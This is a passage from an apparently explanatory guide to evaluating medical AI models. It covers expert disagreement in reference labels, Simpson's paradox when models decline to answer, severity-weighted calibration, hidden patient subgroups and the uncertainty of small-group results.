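where $TP$ counts the positive cases the reader flags, $FP$ the negative cases she flags, and $FN$ the positive cases she misses. If a share $m$ of $N$ cases is positive, the coin model gives expected values of $mNp$ for $TP$, $(1-m)N(1-p)$ for $FP$ and $mN(1-p)$ for $FN$. Putting these into the formula gives

$$\text{expected } F_1 = \frac{2mp}{2mp + 1 - p}$$

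| Chance of choosing the majority answer ($p$) | Share of positive cases ($m$) | Expected accuracy | Expected precision | Expected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 60% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The last row describes a rare disease. Of 1,000 patients, 10 have it, and the expert finds 9 of them. She also flags 99 of the 990 healthy patients. Only 9 of her 108 flags are right, so her F1 is about 0.15 even though she agrees with the majority on 90% of patients.

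That figure depends on experts disagreeing as often about healthy patients as about ill ones. Most healthy patients probably show no sign of a rare disease, so experts would nearly always agree about them. If the same expert sided with the majority on 99% of the healthy patients, she would flag only about 10 of them and her F1 would be 0.62. A low F1 on a rare disease is therefore not enough to show that the experts disagreed.

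The coin model also doesn't limit the accuracy of every system. Elangovan and colleagues write that expected accuracy at $p = 0.6$ is 60% for people and machines alike, but their derivation covers only a person or model that votes like another member of the panel. A model that had learned to predict the panel's majority could do better. In work by Richie and colleagues that they discuss, models reached an F1 of 67% and people reached 57%. Elangovan and colleagues reply that any score from 50% to 70% is unsurprising on 100 cases with $p = 0.6$. Chance would be a weaker explanation for the same gap on a larger test.

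### Chest X-rays sorted by agreement

To test the idea, Elangovan and colleagues used 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford's hospitals. Five radiologists had independently recorded whether each X-ray showed each of nine findings, and their majority vote was the reference label. Three other radiologists had read the same X-rays. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Pro, 3 and 3.1) the same yes-or-no questions, then grouped the results for each finding by how the five labelling radiologists had voted.

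The three other radiologists had an average accuracy of 0.95 on cases where the five had been unanimous and 0.63 on cases where the five had split 3 to 2. The coin model predicts 1 and 0.6. The radiologists probably fell short of 1 because five matching votes don't prove that every radiologist would agree.

Elangovan and colleagues also sorted about 200,000 mammogram readings in this way, but that comparison is weaker. No independent doctor had read the images, so the researchers simulated one by picking at random from the labels that made up the answer key. The simulated doctor therefore always scores 100% on the unanimous cases.

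The results for support devices, such as breathing tubes, drips and pacemakers, show how much the comparison between models and radiologists can depend on the vote.

| Vote of the five | X-rays | F1, radiologists | F1, Gemini 3 | F1, GPT-5.1 | Accuracy, radiologists | Accuracy, Gemini 3 | Accuracy, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
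| 4 to 1 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| All | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 93% | 72% | 72% |

The models trailed the radiologists by 22 F1 points on the unanimous cases but were slightly ahead on the 3-to-2 cases. Elangovan and colleagues put this lead at about 4 points on average over the four models, but their tables show only 1 to 3 points, and all four models were behind on accuracy.

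Frequent "yes" answers explain the lead in F1. Of the 50 contested X-rays, 29 had a device according to the majority, so a program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.73, above the radiologists' 0.72. GPT-5.1's accuracy and F1 together imply that it answered "yes" on at least 47 of the 50. On the unanimous cases, the same tendency hurt performance, because both models must have reported a device on about half of the X-rays that had none.

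Some of that gap may come from differing definitions of a support device. The prompt asked whether the patient had support devices but didn't explain what counts as one, so a model may have included items, such as electrodes on the skin, that the radiologists ignored. Results on the unanimous group show that something is wrong, but someone has to examine the errors to find the cause.

### How a pooled score hides the gap

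Overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by group size. For support devices, 69% of the X-rays were unanimous, so the overall gap in accuracy between the radiologists and Gemini 3 was still 21 points. If 345 of the X-rays had been contested and only 50 unanimous, with the same accuracy in each group, the overall gap would have been about 9 points and the model would have looked much closer to expert level.

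F1 can hide even more, because it depends heavily on how the positive cases are split between unanimous and contested ones. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 had an F1 of 0.35 on the unanimous cases and the radiologists had 0.70, although their overall scores were close, at 0.66 and 0.68. Only 6 of the 151 X-rays that the majority called positive were unanimous, so the overall F1 almost entirely reflects contested positives.

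The 0.35 is also uncertain because only six X-rays showed enlarged hearts. The published figures imply that Gemini 3 detected four of the six and wrongly flagged 13 of the 156 normal hearts. Detecting one more or one fewer would have changed its F1 noticeably. In accuracy, the radiologists led by 7 points on the unanimous cases and by 6 overall, so pooling the cases hid very little of their lead.

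Contested cases can also mislead a hospital choosing between two models. On atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher F1 than Gemini 3 on cases where experts split 3 to 2 (0.65 against 0.57), but a much lower F1 on unanimous cases (0.40 against 0.67). Half of the contested X-rays were positive, so answering "yes" to all of them would have given an F1 of 0.67, higher than either model's.

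Contested cases still carry some information. Elangovan and colleagues reanalysed almost 10,000 sentence pairs for which five people had each judged whether one sentence follows from the other. On the unanimous pairs, the best of four models scored 89% and the worst 69%. On the 1,599 pairs with a 3-to-2 vote, the same two models scored 61% and 50%. This 11-point gap is about half the 20-point gap on unanimous pairs, but it is far too big to be due to chance. An evaluator with only contested cases can therefore still compare models if there are enough cases, but 50 X-rays are too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

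Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting results by how much the experts agree whenever the experts don't score highly, and they distrust any overall score below 80% on yes-or-no questions. This threshold is a rule of thumb, and it can miss problems with rare findings. On pneumonia, the radiologists had an overall accuracy of 95% but an F1 of only 0.27. More usefully, they advise publishing the number of cases, the number of expert opinions per case and the share of positives for every group, so that readers can spot a result that rests on six patients.

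### Why physicians disagreed in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of expert disagreement in HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations in which physicians judge whether a model's reply meets a written criterion, such as telling the user to seek emergency care. They analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

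The first analysis divided the variation in the judgements into three parts. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4%, so differences in how strictly physicians graded explained little of the variation. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case.

The 81.8% includes variation that isn't disagreement. Some replies meet the criterion and others don't, so the judgements would vary between cases even if physicians always agreed. A rough calculation from the rate of disagreement suggests that these differences between replies make up almost 30% of the case-specific part. A separate analysis of disagreement itself supports the same conclusion more directly, since the criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the disagreement.

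Other features explained very little of the disagreement either. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a reliable difference. A statistical model that used features such as the length of the reply predicted disagreement with an AUROC of 0.58, and one that used a numerical summary of the full text did no better than chance. A hospital therefore probably can't use a program to pick out the messages its nurses would disagree about and has to ask the nurses instead.

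One cause stood out. A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, which gave 8,526 tagged cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only irreducible (medicine has no clear answer) | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
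| Some reducible (missing context or unclear wording) | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing context and unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, roughly doubling the rate. Genuine medical ambiguity had no measurable effect. The 95% interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so the true rate of disagreement on those cases could be about 11% to 16%.

Even so, the tags explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. Nobody in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so we don't know how large this effect is there.

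### Agreement is not certainty

Elangovan and colleagues measure certainty by how much experts agree. The HealthBench results are a reason to distinguish agreement from certainty, because physicians disagreed no more often on questions that medicine can't settle than on questions without any uncertainty.

The two studies asked experts to do different things, which probably accounts for much of the contrast. A radiologist has to say whether the heart is enlarged, even when it is borderline. A HealthBench physician judges a reply, and if the evidence doesn't favour either of two treatments, every physician can agree that a good reply presents both. The HealthBench finding therefore shows that doctors can agree on how to respond to an ambiguous case, which is closer to what a hospital needs from a model that answers messages. It doesn't show that they would agree on the diagnosis.

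In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) informally reviewed photographs of skin conditions with two dermatologists, choosing cases with especially uncertain labels. Here too, the dermatologists attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to labelling mistakes. Stutz and colleagues call such uncertainty "inherent", because no number of extra opinions on the same photograph would remove it. But a dermatologist who sees the patient can feel a lump or take a biopsy, so some of it is reducible in practice.

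The right response to a 3-to-2 vote among doctors depends on its cause. If the case lacks a fact, the evaluator can add it and collect new votes, or leave the case unchanged and credit models that ask for it. If the doctors were careless, more votes will help. If both answers are medically defensible, the test should accept both. Marking the minority answer as an error is a mistake in all three situations, and it can be hard to distinguish a model that was simply wrong from one that agreed with two good doctors.

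Unanimous experts can also be wrong. Five dermatologists may all judge from a photograph that a mole is harmless, and a biopsy may later show that it was a melanoma.

### The cost of measuring agreement

A hospital that wants to sort its own cases by how much experts agree needs more than two opinions on each. If 60% of nurses would give the majority answer to a message, two nurses will give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so more than half of such messages would look uncontested. Five nurses would all agree on such a message only 9% of the time (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵).

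Suppose that 800 of 1,000 messages are fairly clear, with 90% of nurses favouring the same answer on each, and that the other 200 are contested, with 60% favouring the same answer on each.

| Nurses per message | Readings | Messages on which they all agree | Contested messages among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 760 | 104 |
| 5 | 5,000 | about 490 | about 18 |

Two nurses disagree on 240 messages, and 144 of those are clear ones on which one nurse happened to give the unusual answer. The same problem affects HealthBench, where 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. When those two disagree, we can't tell whether the case was evenly balanced or one physician held an unusual view.

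The hospital could save money by starting with two nurses and asking three more only when the first two disagree, which takes 2,720 readings instead of 5,000. But it would lose much of the information, because the 104 contested messages on which the first two nurses agreed would stay in the uncontested group. Many test sets use a third doctor to settle disagreements between two others. Elangovan and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the answer certain, because a different third doctor might have decided the other way.

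The hospital needs even more nursing time if it wants to certify a low error rate. To put a 95% upper bound of 1% on the error rate, it needs about 300 answers without an error. If the model answers every message and the hospital counts only those on which five nurses agree, it has to collect about 610 messages and 3,060 readings. At three minutes per reading, that takes about 150 hours of nursing time. If the model answers only a quarter of the unanimous messages, the readings take about 600 hours.

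### Scoring against the spread of opinion

An evaluator can keep all the expert answers and score the model against them instead of sorting cases by agreement. In the first section's example, six of ten clinicians would deal with a message today and four would deal with it next week. Suppose one model gives "today" a probability of 60% and another gives it 100%. If "today" is the only right answer, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0, so the second model looks better. If the evaluator scores both models against each of the ten answers, the average scores are 0.24 and 0.40, so the first model looks better. Majority labels can therefore reward a model for being more certain than the experts are.

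Stutz and colleagues developed a version of this for photographs of skin conditions. Their classifiers (not language models) chose among 419 conditions, and several dermatologists had given each case a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The earlier method gave a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second and a third of a point for each third, and treated the condition with the most points as the right answer.

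The new method has four steps.

1. A statistical model takes the dermatologists' lists and draws a set of probabilities for the conditions that is compatible with them. It does this 1,000 times for each case.
2. A setting called reliability controls how far the draws can stray from the recorded opinions. High reliability means that the evaluator trusts the dermatologists and the draws barely vary.
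3. For each draw, the evaluator notes the most probable condition and checks whether it is among the classifier's top three.
4. The classifier's score on the case is the share of draws in which it is. The average over all cases is the uncertainty-adjusted accuracy.

In one example, six dermatologists looked at a dark spot. Their two leading diagnoses were haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma. One classifier listed both in its top three, while another listed haemangioma but not melanoma. If haemangioma were treated as the only right answer, both classifiers would get the maximum score. With the new method, the classifier that included melanoma scored 0.99 or 1 and the other scored 0.52 or 0.70, depending on the statistical model.

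For at least a quarter of the cases, the most probable condition changed considerably from draw to draw. A classifier's overall accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar classifiers. The earlier method usually gave higher scores than the new one and could not show this variation. When Stutz and colleagues also required the classifiers to match the dermatologists' second and third choices, scores dropped sharply and the ranking of the classifiers changed.

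Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk removed only some of the uncertainty, and many cases still had support for more than one risk level. A developer who reports "accuracy on high-risk cases" has therefore already chosen which contested cases to count as high-risk.

The method requires a value for the experts' reliability, and nobody knows the right one. Stutz and colleagues therefore report results for a range of values, and a buyer who wants one number has to decide how much to trust the dermatologists. The method also can't distinguish disagreement caused by an ambiguous case from disagreement caused by carelessness. Elangovan and colleagues argue that scoring against the spread of answers doesn't solve the problem they describe, since a real expert would still do badly on cases with very mixed opinions. They base this on the coin model and don't test it on such scores.

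The share of clinicians who hold a view can differ from the probability that the view is right. If six in ten clinicians would see a patient today, it doesn't follow that 60% of such patients need to be seen today. A model that matched the clinicians' opinions perfectly would reproduce any mistakes they share.

### Scoring against later outcomes

Another option is to ignore the experts' opinions and wait for the patient's outcome. The study of ADNEX counted cancers, so a predicted probability of 10% could be compared with the share of women with that prediction who had malignant tumours. For a triage model, the outcome might be admission to hospital within a week.

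Of these approaches, only checking answers against what later happened to the patients can show that a model is better than the experts. If the majority vote is counted as the right answer, a model that disagrees with it is wrong by definition. Suppose that nurses disagree about 100 messages and that 12 of the patients turn out to need emergency care. If the nurses' majority vote would have caught 7 of the 12 and the model catches 10 with no more false alarms, that is a reason to prefer the model, but a weak one because 12 patients is a small sample.

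Outcomes can also be misleading because treatment changes them. A patient who receives antibiotics the same day may never become seriously ill, and her appointment will look unnecessary. Many patients' outcomes are missing altogether. Doctors mainly biopsy moles that look suspicious, so a melanoma that everyone thought harmless may not appear in the records for years.

An outcome also doesn't show whether a decision was reasonable. If one patient in 50 with a certain kind of chest pain is having a heart attack, sending all 50 to hospital may be right, although 49 are not having one. A hospital can use outcomes to check the model's probabilities, but to act on those probabilities it still has to decide how many unnecessary referrals it would accept to avoid missing one heart attack.

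### The contested cases a hospital still has to handle

The main objection to judging models on cases where experts agree is that staff need the least help with those cases. A nurse rarely wants a second opinion about crushing chest pain, but she does want one about a message describing symptoms that could be indigestion or a heart problem, and her colleagues would probably disagree about that message. Some triage tests label such messages "edge" cases and separate them from the rest. A hospital that leaves them out of its evaluation but still sends them to the model has no evidence about the cases where the model's answer makes the most difference.

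Excluding cases can also change a test unintentionally. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 318 cases that three dermatologists had all found clear enough to assess. The researchers could use only 78 of them because the public data didn't always show which dermatologist had made which diagnosis. The dermatologists were less confident and agreed less on those 78 than on the 240 excluded cases. The study compares models with individual dermatologists by leaving one dermatologist out of the reference panel at a time, which is a fair way to give both the same test. But by the reasoning of Elangovan and colleagues, weak agreement brings the scores of models and experts closer together, so the filtering may have made the models look closer to the dermatologists than they are.

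A hospital can use agreed and contested cases for different decisions. A model that makes many errors on cases where five experts agree is unfit to work alone on that task, whatever its overall score. Doing well on those cases shows only that a model can handle what experts find clear, which may be enough to let it answer clear messages if the hospital can recognise them when they arrive. No panel of five nurses will have voted on a new message, and the HealthBench analysis suggests that the text alone is a poor guide to whether experts would agree on it.

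The model's own confidence might be a better one if it is clearly lower on messages on which the nurses disagreed. A hospital could check this with cases it has already sorted. The CheXpert test can't show whether confidence is lower on disputed cases, because the models were prompted only for a yes or a no.

When physicians disagree about the diagnosis for a patient's message, the hospital can check whether the model's reply asked for the missing fact, mentioned the dangerous possibility and told the patient when to seek help, instead of judging its diagnosis. Physicians can often still agree on these points. Besides dividing the results by whether physicians agree, the hospital can divide them by task, patient group and severity. Severity matters because a disputed message about a rash carries much less risk than one about chest pain.

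## Results broken down by task, severity and patient group

A hospital that breaks down its results by type of case may find that the model with the higher overall score is worse on every type. This can happen when models can decline to answer, because each model's overall score then covers only the cases it answered.

### A worse model with a better score

Suppose a test has 500 easy and 500 hard cases. Model X answers all of them, while Model Y answers all the easy cases and only 50 of the hard ones.

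| | Easy cases right | Hard cases right | All answered cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 475 of 500 (95%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 825 of 1,000 (82.5%) |
| Model Y | 460 of 500 (92%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 490 of 550 (89.1%) |

Y scores more than six points higher overall, although it is less accurate on both easy and hard cases. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Hard cases make up half of X's answers but only 9% of Y's, so they pull X's average down much further. If X also answered the 500 easy cases and 50 typical hard ones, it would get 510 of 550 right, or 92.7%. (Y probably declined the cases it found hardest, so the 50 it answered may be easier than average, and X might do even better on them.)

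The mix of cases in a clinic changes both scores, even if the models behave exactly as before.

| Share of easy cases | Model X, accuracy | Model Y, accuracy on answered cases | Model Y, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.5% | 76.8% | 19% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 89.1% | 55% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 91.6% | 91% |

X leads when easy cases make up more than about 86% of the total. To work out these figures for its own patients, a hospital needs each model's accuracy and coverage on easy and hard cases separately, not just the overall scores. This works as long as its hard cases are about as hard as the ones in the test.

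*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) found a similar pattern in a real language model. The study had several programs infer the race of 17,998 North Carolina voters from their names and compared the results with what the voters had reported. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, the highest figure of any program, but it labelled only 50.5% of the sample. An older neural network, pyethnicity, labelled everyone and was right 78.5% of the time. Haiku's apparent lead came entirely from which voters it labelled. On those same voters, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time, and on the half of the sample where pyethnicity was most confident, it was right 94.1% of the time.

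### Accuracy by task

Overall accuracy can also hide a task that models do badly. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case presents its facts in stages, with questions along the way. The models gave 16,254 responses, which works out at 258 questions answered three times by each model.

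Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%. The models did best on the final diagnosis, when they had most of the facts. They did worst on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. There, they often fell short of a fully correct answer on more than 80% of the questions.

These figures are compatible because the questions ask for every option that applies. Accuracy seems to give partial credit, while the failure rate counts any missing or extra option as a failure. If a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 20% of the time. In a regression that allowed for differences between questions, accuracy on the differential was about 21 percentage points below accuracy on the final diagnosis, which is a large gap but smaller than the failure rate suggests. The failure rate also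 treats leaving out a heart attack the same as adding an unlikely but harmless condition. No clinicians took the test, so we don't know how often they would have failed.

Rao and colleagues conclude that models aren't ready to advise patients without supervision. Current models may do better, because the study left optional reasoning settings off and newer versions of its most recent models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, have since come out. But a patient's message usually resembles the early stage of a case, when few facts are available. A hospital choosing a model for triage should therefore give more weight to performance on the differential diagnosis than on the final diagnosis.

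The study also proposes a summary score meant to show uneven performance. To calculate it, the researchers plot a model's accuracy in five categories on a radar chart and measure the area of the resulting shape as a share of the largest possible area. If accuracy is $a$ in all five categories, the score is $a^2$, so accuracies of 81% and 90% become 0.66 and 0.81. Rao and colleagues present the wider spread of scores as evidence that accuracy hides important differences, but squaring alone would produce most of that spread. The score also ranks the models almost identically to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98. The five separate accuracies are more useful to a hospital than the summary score.

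Breaking results down by task isn't enough if the results pool several models. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) had three older models answer 2,000 simulated patient questions about 200 radiology reports, once with and once without details such as the patient's age. They report that 98.1% of answers about terminology were accurate and complete, compared with 82.3% of answers about how certain a diagnosis was. The table also covers two other types of question.

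| Question about | Grok 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 98.5% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Certainty of a diagnosis | 92.0% | 92.5% | 62.3% | 82.3% |
| Details of a finding | 91.5% | 89.2% | 68.5% | 83.1% |
| Follow-up | 95.8% | 96.5% | 91.0% | 94.4% |

Most of the drop on diagnostic certainty came from GPT-4o mini, while the other two models lost only about six points. Shin and colleagues describe the contrast as factual versus interpretive questions, but the distinction is loose. They class "Where exactly is the finding in my body?" as interpretive, and all three models did fairly well on follow-up, which seems to require more interpretation.

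Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers. On a sample of 1,200, its grades matched the radiologists' final grades 90.5% of the time. The radiologists had read Gemini's reasoning before settling those grades, which probably raised the agreement.

### Weighting errors by severity

Models can differ more in how many serious errors they make than in how many inadequate answers they give. In the radiology study, GPT-4o mini gave about three times as many inadequate answers as Grok (644 against 202), but about 15 times as many with a clinically serious error (108 against 7). Shin and colleagues elsewhere report 113 serious errors for GPT-4o mini, which hardly changes the ratio. GPT-4o mini's stated confidence would not have helped to catch its inadequate answers. Among answers where it rated its confidence at least 8 out of 10, 16.1% were inadequate, the same share as among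 all its answers.

Some researchers build severity into a single score. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025), in *MedBayes-Lite*, multiply each bin's calibration error by a severity weight:

$$\text{CUS} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr| \times P_b \times w_b$$

Here $P_b$ is the share of cases in bin $b$, and $w_b$ is its weight, from 1 for routine questions to 3 for topics such as medication. Without the weights, the formula is the ordinary expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose half the questions are about medication and half are routine, and the two kinds fall into separate bins. A model that is overconfident by 10 points only on the medication questions has an ECE of 0.05 and a weighted score of 0.15. If the same overconfidence affects only the routine questions, both scores are 0.05.

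The score penalises underconfidence as much as overconfidence, although only overconfidence would lead to a patient receiving a wrong answer. The score also depends on how the questions are weighted. Hossain and colleagues sort questions into 13 categories by keywords and patterns. "Acute" and "sepsis" put a question in the most severe category, while a question that matches no rule counts as routine. A patient's message such as "my chest feels tight since this morning" contains none of the keywords they give as examples, so it could get the lowest weight.

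The score has a strong reported correlation, 0.88, with the rate of harmful errors, defined as confident wrong answers in severe categories. Some of that correlation is built in, because the weights used in the score also determine which categories count as severe. But the score adds some information beyond ECE, since the two together explained 79% of the variation in harmful errors, compared with 60% for ECE alone.

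MedBayes-Lite is designed to reduce these errors. It runs a model 15 times with parts of the network randomly switched off, averages the results, recalibrates the confidence and withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. The table shows results for PubMedBERT, an older model that chooses among given answers, on 3,683 medical entrance exam questions. Temperature scaling takes little compute and recalibrates a model by adjusting all its confidence scores with one number.

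| | Original model | Temperature scaling | MedBayes-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors (confidence of at least 0.8) | 5.6% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.7 | 54.1% | 21.7% | 10.0% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 57.1% | 72.1% | 81.8% |
| Area under the risk–coverage curve (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.375 | 0.392 |

Harmful errors almost disappeared, but the model also stopped answering most questions. The risk–coverage curve didn't improve, so a stricter threshold on the original model would probably have worked about as well. In the most extreme case, another model made no harmful errors on a licensing exam because it answered only about two of the 973 questions (0.2%).

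Hossain and colleagues used exam questions and questions about research abstracts, and Qwen2.5-7B was the only text-generating model they tested. They did not test commercial models, patient records or clinical use. They also altered some questions to see whether confidence would fall. Adding a contradictory symptom lowered it slightly, but changing a number, such as a laboratory value, had almost no effect.

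A severity-weighted total can also hide how many serious errors a model made. If a serious error has three times the weight of a routine one, ten serious errors and thirty routine ones give the same total. Evaluations should therefore report the number of errors at each severity level beside any weighted score, so that a hospital can apply its own weights.

### Recorded and hidden patient groups

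An evaluator can test the effect of a recorded characteristic, such as age or sex, by changing only that detail. Shin and colleagues did something similar, asking each question with and without the patient's age, sex, race and insurance. In one case, when these details were left out, Grok answered that the report did not confirm a rib fracture. When the prompt included the patient's age, 87, Grok treated the fracture as real and gave advice about healing.

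Adding the details turned a good answer into an inadequate one in 317 of 6,000 pairs. But overall accuracy fell by only about 0.8 points, or 48 answers, so about 269 answers must have gone from inadequate to good. Most of the 317 reversals are therefore weak evidence of bias. The change was not statistically significant for any single model, although a pooled analysis found a slightly higher risk of failure.

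Some important patient groups aren't identified in the records. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied classifiers that detected disease in X-rays. One classifier, for pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung), had an overall AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. Doctors insert a drain to treat pneumothorax, so the classifier had apparently learned to use the treatment as a sign of the disease. Its AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients already being treated. Untreated patients are in much more danger and would benefit most from a warning.

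A second classifier found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which a doctor is also more likely to miss. Of the 643 fractures, 38 were subtle.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. Experts can list and label the important types of case in advance, but they may leave one out. Someone can look for patterns in the errors, but may overlook a rare one. A program can also cluster similar cases and compare their error rates. In the pneumothorax data, clustering separated a group with many errors, in which 17% of cases had drains, from a group with few errors, in which 84% did. On another set of X-rays, clustering barely separated the known groups.

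Recent work on medical images still reports this problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures often don't match the characteristics that developers have recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains why clustering can also miss these failures. Networks learn during training to ignore irrelevant differences between images, so their internal representations may not preserve the difference that causes the errors. In written messages, a hidden group might be people writing on behalf of a relative, if the hospital doesn't record who wrote each message.

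### When declining widens the gap

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that a confidence threshold often gives the least help to patients for whom the model is unreliable, though in principle it should protect them. They tested image classifiers and BERT, an early language model, on five datasets in which a misleading clue often appeared alongside the right answer.

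In one dataset, BERT judged how two sentences were related, and negation words were a misleading clue. When it answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. In a set of photographs where gender was a misleading clue to hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as the confidence threshold rose.

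To explain this, Jones and colleagues use the margin, which is the model's confidence if its answer is right and the negative of its confidence if its answer is wrong. With a threshold of 1, the model withholds every answer with a margin between −1 and 1. In an invented example, the margins in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for group A and −0.25 for group B.

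| | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, threshold of 1 | Coverage, threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Group B | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Group B has more answers far below zero than far above it, so wrong answers make up a larger share of the answers that remain. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric curves of this kind, a stricter threshold always raises accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if accuracy starts below. They also found that declining improved accuracy in every group when models were trained to be about equally accurate across groups, but this training requires group labels. A hospital that buys a finished model could instead set a separate threshold for each group, as Salem and colleagues did for questions of different difficulty.

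Recent language models can also decline to answer more often for some groups than for others. In the study by Pipal and colleagues, Haiku was especially likely to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters. White voters were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years. Using another program to fill in the missing labels removed the part of the error that came from declining. Haiku's rates of declining are a poor guide to medical questions, because safety training can make models refuse to infer someone's race. But a hospital would face the same problem if its model mostly declined messages from older patients, because the error rate among its answers would then mainly describe younger ones.

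A model that declines more often for one group is not always less reliable for that group. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites research showing that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, but some groups simply have harder cases. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examines programs (not language models) that predict whether pupils will answer mathematics questions correctly. The programs declined 19% to 22% of predictions for every gender, but 15% to 18% for younger pupils and 22% to 29% for older ones. The paper attributes the age difference to harder questions and does not consider it unfair. A hospital could check for a similar explanation by comparing how often its model declines for older and younger patients with the same symptoms. If older patients' messages really are harder, declining more of them may be right, but those patients will still wait longer for an answer.

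### How little a small group can show

Dividing the results more finely leaves fewer cases in each group, and the results soon become too uncertain to use. The table gives exact 95% intervals for a model that gets 95% of a group's cases right.

| Cases right | Plausible range for the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 75.1% to 99.9% |
| 95 of 100 | 88.7% to 98.4% |
| 475 of 500 | 92.7% to 96.7% |

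*Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok correctly diagnosed 9, 12 and 13 of its 15 cases (60.0%, 80.0% and 86.7%). The intervals for Grok (roughly 60% to 98%) and ChatGPT (roughly 32% to 84%) overlap widely, and the paper warns against treating the results as a reliable ranking. Rao and colleagues found more failures on cases about young and middle-aged adults, but age was not a significant predictor in their regression, and their 29 cases would average only about ten per group even if split into just three age groups.

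Testing many small groups also produces false alarms. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in every group, and an evaluator tests it on 20 groups of 20 patients. There is a 59% chance that at least one group will score 75% or lower, and a 93% chance that at least one will score 100%. Someone who saw only the best and worst groups might conclude that the model works perfectly for one and is dangerous for the other.

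Patterns in groups chosen after seeing the results are even weaker evidence. An evaluator with enough characteristics to choose from can nearly always find a combination, such as women over 70 who write at night, that contains several errors. The chest drain finding is more convincing because the difference was large and had a plausible explanation, but like any pattern found by examining errors, it needs confirmation on new cases.

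### Fixing the groups and pooling the estimates

A hospital can avoid much of this by writing down the groups before anyone sees the results. The list should be short and include groups where there is reason to expect trouble or where errors would do the most harm. For patient messages, these might include possible emergencies, children, and people writing in a second language. If an error review suggests another group, the hospital can add it for the next test.

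The evaluation should also set a minimum group size. Estimating an accuracy of around 90% to within 5 points takes about 140 cases, while estimating it to within 10 points takes about 35. Only cases relevant to the measure count toward this minimum. For example, a group of 500 patients with 10 emergencies provides only 10 cases for estimating how often the model misses an emergency. If a group is too small, the report should give its size and state that the evidence is insufficient. Leaving the group out could make readers think the model had passed.

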